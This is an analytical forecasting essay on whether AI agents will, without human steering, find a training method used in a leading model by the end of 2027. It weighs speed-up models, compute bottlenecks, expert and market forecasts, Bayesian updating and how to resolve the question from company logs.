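Anthropic's threshold has two routes, one based on acceleration and the other on autonomy, and the company's answers differ. It expects the pace of progress to double but does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to replacing its researchers. In September, it had judged Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" in their *System Card* (2026).

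A company can double its pace without giving up control of its research. Under the partial speed-up formula, a project would move about twice as fast if agents did 56% of the work ten times faster. People could still choose every question and interpret every ambiguous result in the other 44%. That human work would then take up almost nine-tenths of the shortened project, so research judgement would limit progress more than before.

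METR found much the same division at Anthropic. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important steps in training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. METR also saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop the acceleration.

Someone making a forecast about 2027 could count this acceleration twice. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for time horizons comes from recent models, which AI had already helped to build. If forecasters project that trend forward and then double the result because of METR's findings at Anthropic, they are using much of the same evidence again.

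An acceleration factor is also the wrong measure for answering the strict question. A single method that saved 5% of the computation used to train a leading model would be enough for a "yes" if an agent found it without steering. That discovery would hardly change an acceleration factor of 1.9, and the factor could reach 3 without any such discovery.

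## Whether AI research will follow mathematics within a year

To expect agents to find new methods on their own within a year takes a further argument, and Patel drew one from mathematics in an essay on 13 November 2026. Patel thinks that AI could equal the best human AI researchers in as little as a couple of months. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents are already excellent at well-scoped problems whose answers a program can check.
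2. AI research consists largely of such problems, because developers can measure whether a new way of training a model works.
3. AI research rewards persistence and the joining of known ideas, and for fifteen years it has needed little new theory.
4. The surge in mathematics will therefore reach AI research soon.

Patel thinks agents' skills will matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject, so an agent that works through a list of conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies want models that work, so a company gains if thousands of small changes make training cheaper, even if nobody learns much from them.

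This autumn's proofs leave little doubt that agents are good at well-scoped problems. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, agents can also often complete huge programming projects if the result is easy to check. But they have more trouble when the work needs clever ideas, because they then can't rely as much on small, repeated improvements. Patel's conclusion therefore depends on how much of AI research agents can do in small steps that they can check.

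### What it costs to check an idea

Patel's main example of a check is held-out loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) quotes the critic Cindy Wu, who objected that somebody has to define the metric first. Wu called this "most of the game", since a vague aim has to be turned into a score that an AI can't cheat.

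Patel replied that researchers already rely on held-out loss to make progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Other measures would suit any kind of AI, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also argued that good learning algorithms are general, so they improve results on many measures. The inventors of the transformer, for example, wanted to beat the best translation systems, but their design also proved good at writing text and generating images.

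That answer works well for a new learning algorithm but less well for a particular fault such as sycophancy, because a model can be sycophantic however well it predicts text. When agents tried to fix ten such faults, their gains carried over to new tests only because people had supplied several benchmarks for each fault.

Wu also thought Patel had overlooked how hard it is to get good training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, using perhaps as much as $100,000 of computing. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the data improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in another field. Patel infers that an agent that can do machine-learning research could also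 improve the data.

Even so, getting a clear score can take a lot of computation. A proof checker can test an argument without training anything, but a new training method has no score until someone trains a model with it. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes at five minutes each, or 58 hours on one GPU. If each test had needed a week on 1,000 GPUs, the same search would have taken more than 13 years on those GPUs.

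Developers save money by testing ideas on small models first, but those tests can mislead them. Some gains disappear in a larger model, as happened when Anthropic took a method its agents had developed for supervising AI and tried it on a production model. Other ideas may help only large models, so they fail the small test and nobody tries them again. Davidson (2026) warns in *Updates from METR report* that much progress may depend on such algorithms. If so, agents could run millions of small experiments and still miss the most valuable methods. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because a valid proof doesn't need to be retested at a larger scale.

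### Could an agent have invented the transformer?

Patel's example of joining known ideas is the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Its central component, attention, lets a model use any earlier part of a text directly instead of passing information along word by word. Many researchers had already identified attention as a way to train models in parallel and handle longer texts. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, argues that somebody could therefore have invented the transformer two years earlier. An agent that had read the whole literature and could work without rest might have done so.

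The example is plausible, but it benefits from hindsight. Attention was one of many promising components in 2015, and nobody knew which of them belonged together. Fifty components can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, and each combination needs at least one training run with settings good enough to test it fairly. Patel also picked the example because it succeeded. In Owen's experiment, the closest modern test, agents given a clear score to improve could not match SDPO, a human invention.

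### Finding a question worth asking

Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proving a statement is a different skill from finding one worth proving. The number of statements that would fit on one line of a journal page exceeds the number of particles in the observable universe. With 50 symbols and 80 characters, for example, there are about 10¹³⁶ possible lines, against roughly 10⁸⁰ particles. Even if a machine could prove any true statement in a microsecond, working through them one by one would not get it to the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians find good questions after looking at only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

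Ord also measures the value of a question in bits, units of information. The answer to a yes-or-no question adds one bit. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question behind it already contained 199. Ord thinks finding the right question can easily be half the work or more, though the bit count doesn't mean it took 199 times as much work as the answer.

Ord saw very little evidence either way on whether AI can ask good questions. Researchers have no good benchmark for the skill, so they have no good way to reward a model for it in training. Ord wrote this in August, before agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem or helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Those results don't show whether AI can ask good questions, because people had posed both problems.

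Patel quotes Ord but draws the opposite lesson, that if AI can solve a Millennium problem without knowing how to ask deep questions, it may not need that skill to transform AI research. Patel has a point, because AI companies already know their main question, which is how to get a better model from the same computing power. But an agent must still choose which of many possible changes to test. Ord compares this kind of choice to a scientist's search for a hypothesis. When a test takes a week on a thousand chips, an agent with poor research judgement will use up its budget before it finds anything.

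### How a speed-up could compound

One reader who uses AI at work told Patel that it was nowhere near this good. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but replied that AI only has to become very good at AI research. AI agents with that skill could then make as much progress in a year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting models would be better at everything else.

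Cotra made a similar argument from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Better models speed up researchers, who then produce better models sooner. If that continues, Cotra wrote, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

A simplified calculation shows how the date can come so close. At twice the old pace, a company makes a year's worth of progress in six months. Suppose that each such year's worth of progress multiplies the pace by *g*. The next year's worth then takes 6/*g* months, the one after that 6/*g*² months, and so on. The total is

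6 × (1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + …) = 6*g* / (*g* − 1) months

| *g* | Time until progress becomes infinite on paper | Progress in the first 12 months, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | No limit |
| 1.5 | 18 months | About 2.8 |
| 1.25 | 30 months | About 2.3 |
| 1.1 | 66 months | About 2.1 |

Real progress would hit a limit first, because with a *g* of 2 the sixth year's worth of progress would have to take less than six days, hardly enough time to train a large model. The table is more useful for showing how much the total depends on *g*. In this version, "within a year" requires a *g* of 2. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while it made nearly two years' worth of progress, which suggests a *g* of about 1.4 and a total of 21 months. Even that may be too short, because it treats the whole speed-up as feedback from AI, and METR thinks other causes mattered more at the start.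 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates a great deal.

Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and gives a reason why *g* could be lower. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the doubled pace. If its contribution grew only that fast, *g* would be 1, and progress would continue at twice the old speed without an explosion. The estimate that Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast is also "very uncertain", according to Cotra, who had not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

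### Whether labour can replace computing power

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress, mainly because of doubts about computing power. He and Kokotajlo debated the question on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They discussed whether AI could make about ten years of progress in six months by improving itself, with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, which Patel summarises as about 20% before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks it is more than 50% likely in the same period. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027.

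Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence in the feedback, but does not claim to know that it would fail. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, tries to estimate the feedback's strength by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it has to grow. It finds that the software probably improves faster. If so, doubling the effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and each round of improvement is larger than the last. The paper names the fixed amount of computing power as one of two major obstacles.

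Researchers who think faster still have to wait for their experiments. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, observes that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time. Economists describe such limits with a formula:

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *R* is the rate of progress in algorithms, *L* is research labour and *K* is computing power for experiments, and all three start at 1. The value of ρ reflects how easily labour can replace computing power. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of *L* times *K*, which is Cotra's simple model, and *R* can grow without limit. If ρ is below 0, *R* has a ceiling however much labour a company adds. With *K* held at 1, three values of ρ give these rates:

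| Research labour | ρ near 0: no ceiling | ρ = −0.25: ceiling of 16 | ρ = −1: ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 8.3 | 2.0 |

Cotra estimates that algorithms at Anthropic are improving two to three times as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 2. Davidson also argues that the speed-up so far rules out the strongest bottleneck views, which some economists hold. The evidence can't rule out a ceiling of 16, because with ten times the labour, that ceiling would only reduce the speed-up from 3.2 to 2.7, and nobody can measure progress that precisely. Davidson thinks bottlenecks that appear later were always more plausible. On this evidence, Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

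Anthropic's computing power for experiments may also have grown faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers this a likely cause of the acceleration, and METR's finding about training computation does not rule it out. In Cotra's model, improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times as much labour, but it would take only 3.1 times as much if experimental computing power had also doubled relative to its old trend.

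This possibility also weakens one of Davidson's arguments. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress is faster, but doubts that AI labour caused it, must believe that each unit of research effort now achieves more, which would also strengthen the feedback loop. But extra chips come from outside the loop, so if they caused the acceleration, both links in the loop could be as weak as before. Agents also need chips, so a company that runs a million of them may have fewer left for experiments.

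### Dates for a superhuman AI researcher

Lifland and colleagues used METR's finding to forecast when AI will meet their definition of a superhuman AI researcher. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match AI's estimated contribution in November | Median of February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
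| Extending the speed-up of software research as models improve | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own speed | Mid-2028 |

All of the forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance before 2029. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50%.

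The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks in the table, because most of them depend on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. For instance, Patel notes that Anthropic reported Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Almost any way of extending a trend that steep gives an early date.

The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. A speed-up like the one METR reported was very unlikely under the model, so Lifland and colleagues got the new date by keeping only the small share of runs that produced such a speed-up. If the model failed to predict the speed-up because it left something out, those runs could match November's figure for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to 2027.

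Lifland and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say they published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. They also caution that staff may overestimate their own speed, and they could not firmly establish why their model had been wrong. As recently as July, a preliminary update from the AI Futures Project had estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues then moved their dates earlier, influenced most by a single report with most of its best evidence redacted.

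They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Tadepalli objects that evidence about AI research cannot support this broader forecast, because progress in other fields may depend on data that are slow to collect. Even if Tadepalli is right, a forecast about AI research alone could still be correct.

### Superb engineering, familiar models

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepts much of Patel's case for rapid progress but expects a less dramatic result. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of GPUs. Lambert argues that this will make experiments far easier but will not make models "dramatically different in nature".

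Lambert's reasons are close to Patel's. Developers can measure exactly how much text a chip processes per second during training, and how much each answer costs. In the past few years, companies have cut the cost of running a model by 10% to 30% even after setting its price. Lambert expects agents to optimise the whole process until it approaches the chips' physical limits. Those savings run out after a few years because the chips' capacity limits them. The agents Patel describes would keep finding better algorithms, which have no such obvious limit.

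In Patel's September debate, O'Neill said that much depends on how far today's method, transformers trained with reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Agents that only refine what already works may find any better designs through persistence if those designs are similar to current ones, but may never reach them if they are very different.

Lambert also thinks agents could plausibly automate pretraining research within two to three years, at least model design and data selection for today's class of systems. That puts the end of the forecast between October 2028 and October 2029. But the strict question requires only one successful method by the end of 2027, and a better way to select data would qualify. So someone can reject superintelligence in 2027, as Lambert does, and still expect agents to find useful training methods on their own fairly soon.

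### What 2027 could settle

The easiest of these disagreements to settle is whether agents' discoveries still work in large models. AI companies will find out each time they try an agent's method in a leading model. If agents are as good at this as Patel expects, several such methods should succeed during 2027. Outsiders will learn the answer only if the companies publish their results.

The dispute over computing power should also become clearer if AI keeps speeding up researchers. Suppose the gain in labour grows from 10 times to 100 times. With no ceiling, algorithms would then improve about ten times as fast as they did before AI sped up research. They would improve about five times as fast with a ceiling of 16, and at most twice as fast with a ceiling of 2. Even rough measurements could distinguish these outcomes. To interpret the measurements, an evaluator such as METR would need to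 know how much computing power went to experiments and have a better measure of labour than researchers' impressions.

If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and without a deliberate slowdown, that will count against Lifland and colleagues, but only mildly against Kokotajlo, who considers 2027 slightly more likely than not and allows for 2028 or 2029. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include that AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These are easy to check, but they test general ability, and Erdil could be right about computing power even if the laundry prediction fails.

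A year is too short to test Erdil's median of 2040. Lambert's forecast is hard to judge because people could argue indefinitely over whether a new model is different "in nature". Ord's doubt will remain until somebody builds a test of how well agents find research questions. The testers could ask agents and researchers to propose problems, have specialists rank the problems without knowing who wrote them, and check a few years later which ones had led to further work.

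## Setting a probability and revising it as evidence arrives

The strict question is whether, by 31 December 2027, a leading AI model will include a method that an agent found without human steering. Nobody has measured most of what the answer depends on, so every input to the estimate below is illustrative. Writing the inputs down still helps, because a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and see how much the estimate changes.

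### Choosing a base rate

No such event is publicly known, so a plain count of past cases would give 0%. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After *n* years without a success, it gives the next year a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). The result depends heavily on what the forecaster counts:

| Comparison class | Calculation | Chance for 2027 |
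|---|---|---|
| Years since 1965, when Good described self-improving machines | 1 / (61 + 2) | 2% |
| Trend-breaking advances in AI | One every ten years | 10% |
| Years since the start of 2024, the year of The AI Scientist | 1 / (3 + 2) | 20% |
| New methods in the leading models of 2027 | 50 methods, each with a 1% chance of qualifying | 39% |
| One-year predictions in the State of AI Report | 33 hits out of 69 | 48% |

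The count from 1965 is the worst guide, since for most of those years no agent could have tried. The count from 2024 is more reasonable, though three years is a very short record. The 10% is Redwood Research's estimate of how often a breakthrough is big enough to break the trend in automating software engineering. A method that saves 5% of training compute is a much smaller achievement, so 10% is probably too low.

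Outsiders don't know how many new methods go into a year's leading models, and both the 50 and the 1% are guesses. With a 3% chance per method, the result would be 78%. The calculation is useful mainly as a reminder that one success is enough. The State of AI figure measures how well one group of forecasters picks its predictions, which has little to do with this event. A starting point of 20% is defensible, but so is 10% or 30%.

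### Moving forecasts to the same deadline

Other people's forecasts are a useful check, but they usually have different deadlines. Suppose the event is equally likely to happen in any month, given that it hasn't happened yet. A probability *p* over *T* months then becomes, over *t* months,

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*)

A 50% chance within two years therefore means a chance of 1 − √0.5, or about 29%, within one year. Halving 50% to 25% would be wrong, because a 25% chance each year gives only a 44% chance over two years.

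Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involved by the end of 2028, about 32 months from May 2026. If the monthly chance were constant, the probability by the end of 2027 would be 44%. Clark's figure for 2027 was 30%. If that also meant by the end of the year, the two forecasts imply a monthly chance about 2.6 times as high in 2028 as before then.

It is sensible to expect the rate to rise. A constant rate suits events whose causes stay the same, but agents are improving quickly, so an agent in December 2027 should have a much better chance of finding a useful method than one in January. If the rate in the second year is double the rate in the first, a 50% chance over two years means only a 21% chance in the first year. If it is triple, the first-year chance is 16%. The rate could also fall later. If agents still could not do the work after several more generations of models,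 a forecaster would have reason to suspect an obstacle that further improvement of the same kind won't remove.

The conversion also has to exclude months that have already passed. By early December 2026, Clark's forecast, which ran to the end of 2027, had only 13 months left. Assuming a constant rate, someone who accepted the 60% in May and had seen no such system since should have lowered the 44% to 31%.

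A forecast with several deadlines can be revised without a formula when one of them passes. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, traders bet on when Google will report reaching a risk level it has defined for AI that can do machine-learning research. In October 2025 the prices implied a 37% chance of a report before 2027 and a 55% chance before 2028, which leaves 18% for 2027 itself. If Google has reported nothing by the end of 2026, only the other 63% remains, and the chance of a report in 2027 becomes 18 in 63, or 29%. The price for July 2028 was also 55%, which implies no chance of a first report in the first half of that year. Inconsistent prices like these are common in markets with few traders.

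Most published forecasts are about a different event from the one in the strict question, and changing the deadline doesn't correct for that. Kokotajlo, for example, thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not, while Erdil thinks it is much less likely. Even if Kokotajlo is right, agents that took over the research in November would probably be too late to get one of their methods into a model released by 31 December.

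### Breaking the event into steps

A forecaster can make a second estimate by listing the steps that have to happen, giving each a probability assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplying those probabilities.

| Step | Strict question | Loose question |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is able to find a good enough result | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| It does so without steering | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| A developer uses the method in a leading model and releases it by 31 December 2027 | 0.6 | Not required |
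| Enough evidence becomes public in time | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All of these | 0.12 | 0.84 |

The 0.8 for ability is fairly generous, given that Owen's agents could not match a recent human invention. It allows for another year of fast improvement and for the very large number of attempts that companies can make. The 0.5 for steering is lower because AI companies have no commercial reason to leave an agent alone. A researcher who notices a promising run will often step in to help, which improves the product but means the result no longer counts as autonomous research.

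Even a good method takes time to adopt. If six months pass between finding a method and releasing a model that uses it, an agent has to find it by the end of June. The last 0.5 reflects how closely companies guard their training methods. Without that factor the product is 0.24, so on these numbers the event is as likely to happen in secret as in public.

The loose question does not require adoption, nor does it require a company to open its logs. People may also pick the best of many results, which makes the second step much easier. The team still has to publish, and an outside group has to reproduce the result in time.

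Small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the result. Raising all four of the strict probabilities by 0.1 gives 23%, and lowering them all by 0.1 gives 6%. Multiplying many steps also tends to give an estimate that is too low. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and few people are willing to write 98% or 99% for a step even when that is justified. People also forget to raise the later probabilities to reflect the success of earlier steps. If an agent has already found a valuable method unaided, agents are probably very good, and a developer is more likely to trust their work.

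A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. The 0.12 is meant to cover every developer. If a forecaster reached it by considering only Anthropic, and believed that two other companies each had the same independent chance, the probability that at least one of the three succeeds would be 0.32. The true figure would be lower, because companies use similar methods and would probably fail for similar reasons.

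The base rate gave an estimate of 20%, and the steps gave 12%. Someone who trusts the second estimate a little more, because it uses what is known about agents, might settle on 15%.

### Indicators to fix in advance

An estimate made in December 2026 should change during 2027, and a forecaster who decides beforehand what would change it is less likely to explain away evidence against it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside groups could track. They include experiments on AI systems, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and company data such as spending on computing power. Many of them concern whether people can still oversee the research, which is separate from whether the strict event will happen.

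Four indicators suit the strict question. Each is similar, but not identical, to one in the paper. The thresholds are examples for a check in July 2027.

| Indicator | Closest measure in Chan and colleagues | Raises the estimate | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interventions per task | Researchers' time; tests of AI alone against people working with AI | Agents finish 80% of day-long research tasks with no help | More than half of their successes on such tasks still need help |
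| Share of adopted ideas that began with agents | Survey of AI's part in major research decisions | At least a tenth of the new methods in a leading model | Agents run most experiments, but people supply every adopted idea |
| Success on tasks of judgement | Tests of picking research ideas | A model agrees with experts as often as other experts do | New models still score near chance |
| Independent replication | Yearly savings in computation | Outsiders confirm a saving of 5% on two sizes of model | Gains keep vanishing on larger models |

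Interventions are the easiest to count, but they may fall either because agents need less help or because people have stopped checking. Chan and colleagues suggest software that records how much time researchers spend on their own experiments and how much they spend instructing agents or reviewing the agents' work. They also propose counting the defects in agents' output. If interventions and defects both fall, agents are probably getting better.

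The share of adopted ideas is the measure closest to the strict question, but no company publishes it. Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff each time they make a major decision, such as launching a large training run, and asking whether an AI's recommendation was "adopted without significant modification". They rate the answers as highly sensitive because the answers would reveal a company's strategy. They also warn that researchers may understate how much AI contributed, to protect their reputations.

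A test of judgement needs fresh material and many more cases than the 92 pairs in TASTE. Replication is hard for a different reason, because outsiders usually have less computing power than the company whose method they are testing. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as training computation rose thirtyfold. A university team that tested a method like this on small models would badly underrate its advantage at larger scale.

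Companies would collect most of these data themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that they might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company raising money would be tempted to overstate it. Many of the measures also lag behind events and can stay flat until very late. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites an example from *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) on a workshop of experts: if agents did everything except set the direction of research, progress might hardly speed up. Automating the direction-setting too could then speed up research dramatically while barely changing the measured share of automated work. So low readings in July would be weaker evidence against automation than high readings would be for it.

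### Updating on a piece of evidence

How far a reading should move the estimate depends on how much likelier it is if the forecast is true than if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. In July 2027 an outside group confirms that an agent's method saves computation on two sizes of model. The forecaster thinks this confirmation had a 40% chance of happening if the strict event will happen and a 10% chance if it won't, a ratio of 4. Multiplying the starting odds by 4 gives 12 to 7, or about 63%. Someone who started at 15% would move to about 41%.

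If July passes without any such confirmation, the estimate should fall. The chance of no confirmation was 60% if the event is going to happen and 90% if it isn't, so the odds shrink by a third and the estimate drops from 30% to 22%. A forecaster who raises the estimate after every success but doesn't lower it when none comes will end up with one that is too high.

A striking result can have a ratio close to 1. Suppose the chance that agents prove another famous theorem in spring 2027 is 95% if the forecast is true and 90% if it is false. The proof would then raise a forecaster's probability from 30% to only 31%. A company's announcement that its agents now do research "autonomously" deserves a low ratio for the same reason, since a company might well say so whether or not the forecast is true. Ten news stories about the same announcement count as one piece of evidence. If a forecaster treated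 two reports of a single replication as independent, each with a ratio of 4, the probability would wrongly rise from 30% to 87%.

People can read the same evidence very differently. In the pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, the prospect of AI beating researchers at month-long projects raised the superforecasters' median forecast from 8% to 18%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. It raised the experts' median only from 20% to 20.5%, a ratio of about 1.03. These ratios are rough because they compare the medians of small groups, but they suggest that forecasters should state their ratios before results arrive. Otherwise, two people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether anything has changed.

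### What panels and markets expect

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2050 with a 25% chance by 2039. This implies roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% × 25%), which makes an estimate of 15% for 2027 look far too high.

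The criteria remove most of the conflict. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that was the world's best machine-learning researcher but a mediocre lawyer would not qualify. The question also resolves "yes" only if most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so forecasters are partly predicting their colleagues' opinions.

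That kind of question has already caused one serious misreading. In an earlier survey, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert's answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" expects most of the panel to choose something else, and may think rapid progress very unlikely. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

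On narrower questions, AI systems have quickly matched or nearly matched the panel's forecasts. In the spring survey, experts expected the best time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In late 2025, the median expert expected a top score on a hard programming benchmark of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the post that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than it looked.

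The panel was furthest off in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or "substantially assist" in solving one, by 2040. At a constant rate, that is about a 6% chance in the first year, and the event happened within that year. The Riemann proof counts however much Alpöge guided it, because the forecast included substantial assistance. These errors are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier for tasks that a program can check, but they are weaker evidence about research judgement.

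Prediction markets give higher probabilities for 2027, mostly for easier events. In June 2026, Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* stood at 63% for publication at one of three leading machine-learning conferences before 2028. A conference can decide that question by changing its authorship rules, regardless of what agents can do. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects medians from Metaculus and Manifold, listed "AI achieves breakthrough independently" at 76% by January 2031. Assuming a constant rate, that implies a 38% chance by the end of 2027, but a breakthrough in any science might count, whereas the strict question covers only AI research.

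Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* (2026) shows why a question's detailed criteria matter. An automated system wrote the question from Chan and colleagues' paper, and the price was 31% after almost no trading. The title sets the cost of the training run at $1 million, but the criteria set it at $10 million. An agent could satisfy the rest of the criteria by starting a run, choosing its learning rate and managing it to completion, without discovering anything. The question also requires OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to announce the run officially, so an unannounced run would count as a "no".

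The market closest to the strict question, on Manifold, uses a better method. Its judges will examine 20 AI research papers and decide whether agents produced at least ten of them with little steering. A person may set the topic, leave, and come back to ask for another experiment, but may not redesign the experiments along the way. Looking at 20 papers lets the judges tell whether such work is routine. However, two of the three judges had not been chosen when betting began, and a paper can count even if it isn't useful to anyone.

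None of these markets contradicts an estimate of 15%, because none requires adoption in a leading model and open logs. Their forecasts are also imperfect on their own questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

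A reader can now ask an AI for a forecast on the exact question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in the latest Metaculus contest, but by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. Alexander says researchers still have to find out how well the skill carries over to less traditional questions. Conditional forecasts, which a forecaster needs to set likelihood ratios, are among the open problems.

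### Settling a disputed outcome

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that traders have a rude word for someone who foresees an event correctly but loses the bet on a technicality. Forecasts of autonomous research leave room for many such technicalities. One Manifold market on AI in mathematics would resolve to "yes" if an AI made a single exceptional "autonomous achievement" before 2030, and it gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. The proof now exists, but a mathematician planned the approach and guided the early work. Traders can therefore dispute the outcome, since the proof matches the market's example but may not count as "autonomous".

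An outside standard prevents some of these arguments. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems* stood at 51% for a breakthrough by the end of 2027. The market uses Epoch AI's list of open problems to define a breakthrough, but it also counts problems that Epoch AI adds later, so the event can become easier or harder after people have bet.

For the strict question, a judge should first establish what happened and then apply the written rule, even if the result seems unfair. Suppose an agent's method saves 6% of the training computation, and the logs show that a researcher restarted a crashed run twice and once told the agent to abandon a line of work. The restarts are technical repairs, but the instruction is steering, so the answer is no. It is still no even though the agent might have abandoned that work anyway, because the question is about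 what it did without steering. The judge could publish a note on how narrowly the case failed, to help people making the next forecast.

For cases the rule doesn't cover, the people who agreed on the question could name three judges in advance, none of whom has bet on it or works for an AI company, and accept their majority vote. They should also name replacements, because a judge may take a job at an AI company during 2027.

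Unpublished evidence is harder to deal with. Redwood Research expected that employees could tell fairly easily whether AI had fully automated their company's research, while the public might have to wait to find out if the company kept its best models internal. But neither an employee's word nor a company's announcement is enough to settle the strict question. An outside evaluator has to read the logs, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

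The evaluator can keep the method secret and still publish a description of the evidence it saw and a yes or no on each criterion, such as whether anybody steered the agent and whether the saving reached 5% on both sizes of model. The company should agree beforehand that the evaluator will publish its verdict whatever it is. Otherwise the company could invite several evaluators and release only the favourable report. The company should also be unable to redact the yes-or-no answers, even if it may redact the reasons.

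If no company opens its logs by 30 June 2028, the strict question resolves to "no", even though the event may have happened. On the illustrative numbers, the event had a 24% chance of happening and a 12% chance of happening with enough evidence in public. After a "no", there is still about a 14% chance (0.12 / 0.88) that an agent did it and outsiders never found out. A careful forecaster would therefore record both the 12% and the 24% in December 2026. The 12% forecast can be scored in 2028, but scoring the 24% forecast has to wait until the logs are released, if they ever are.
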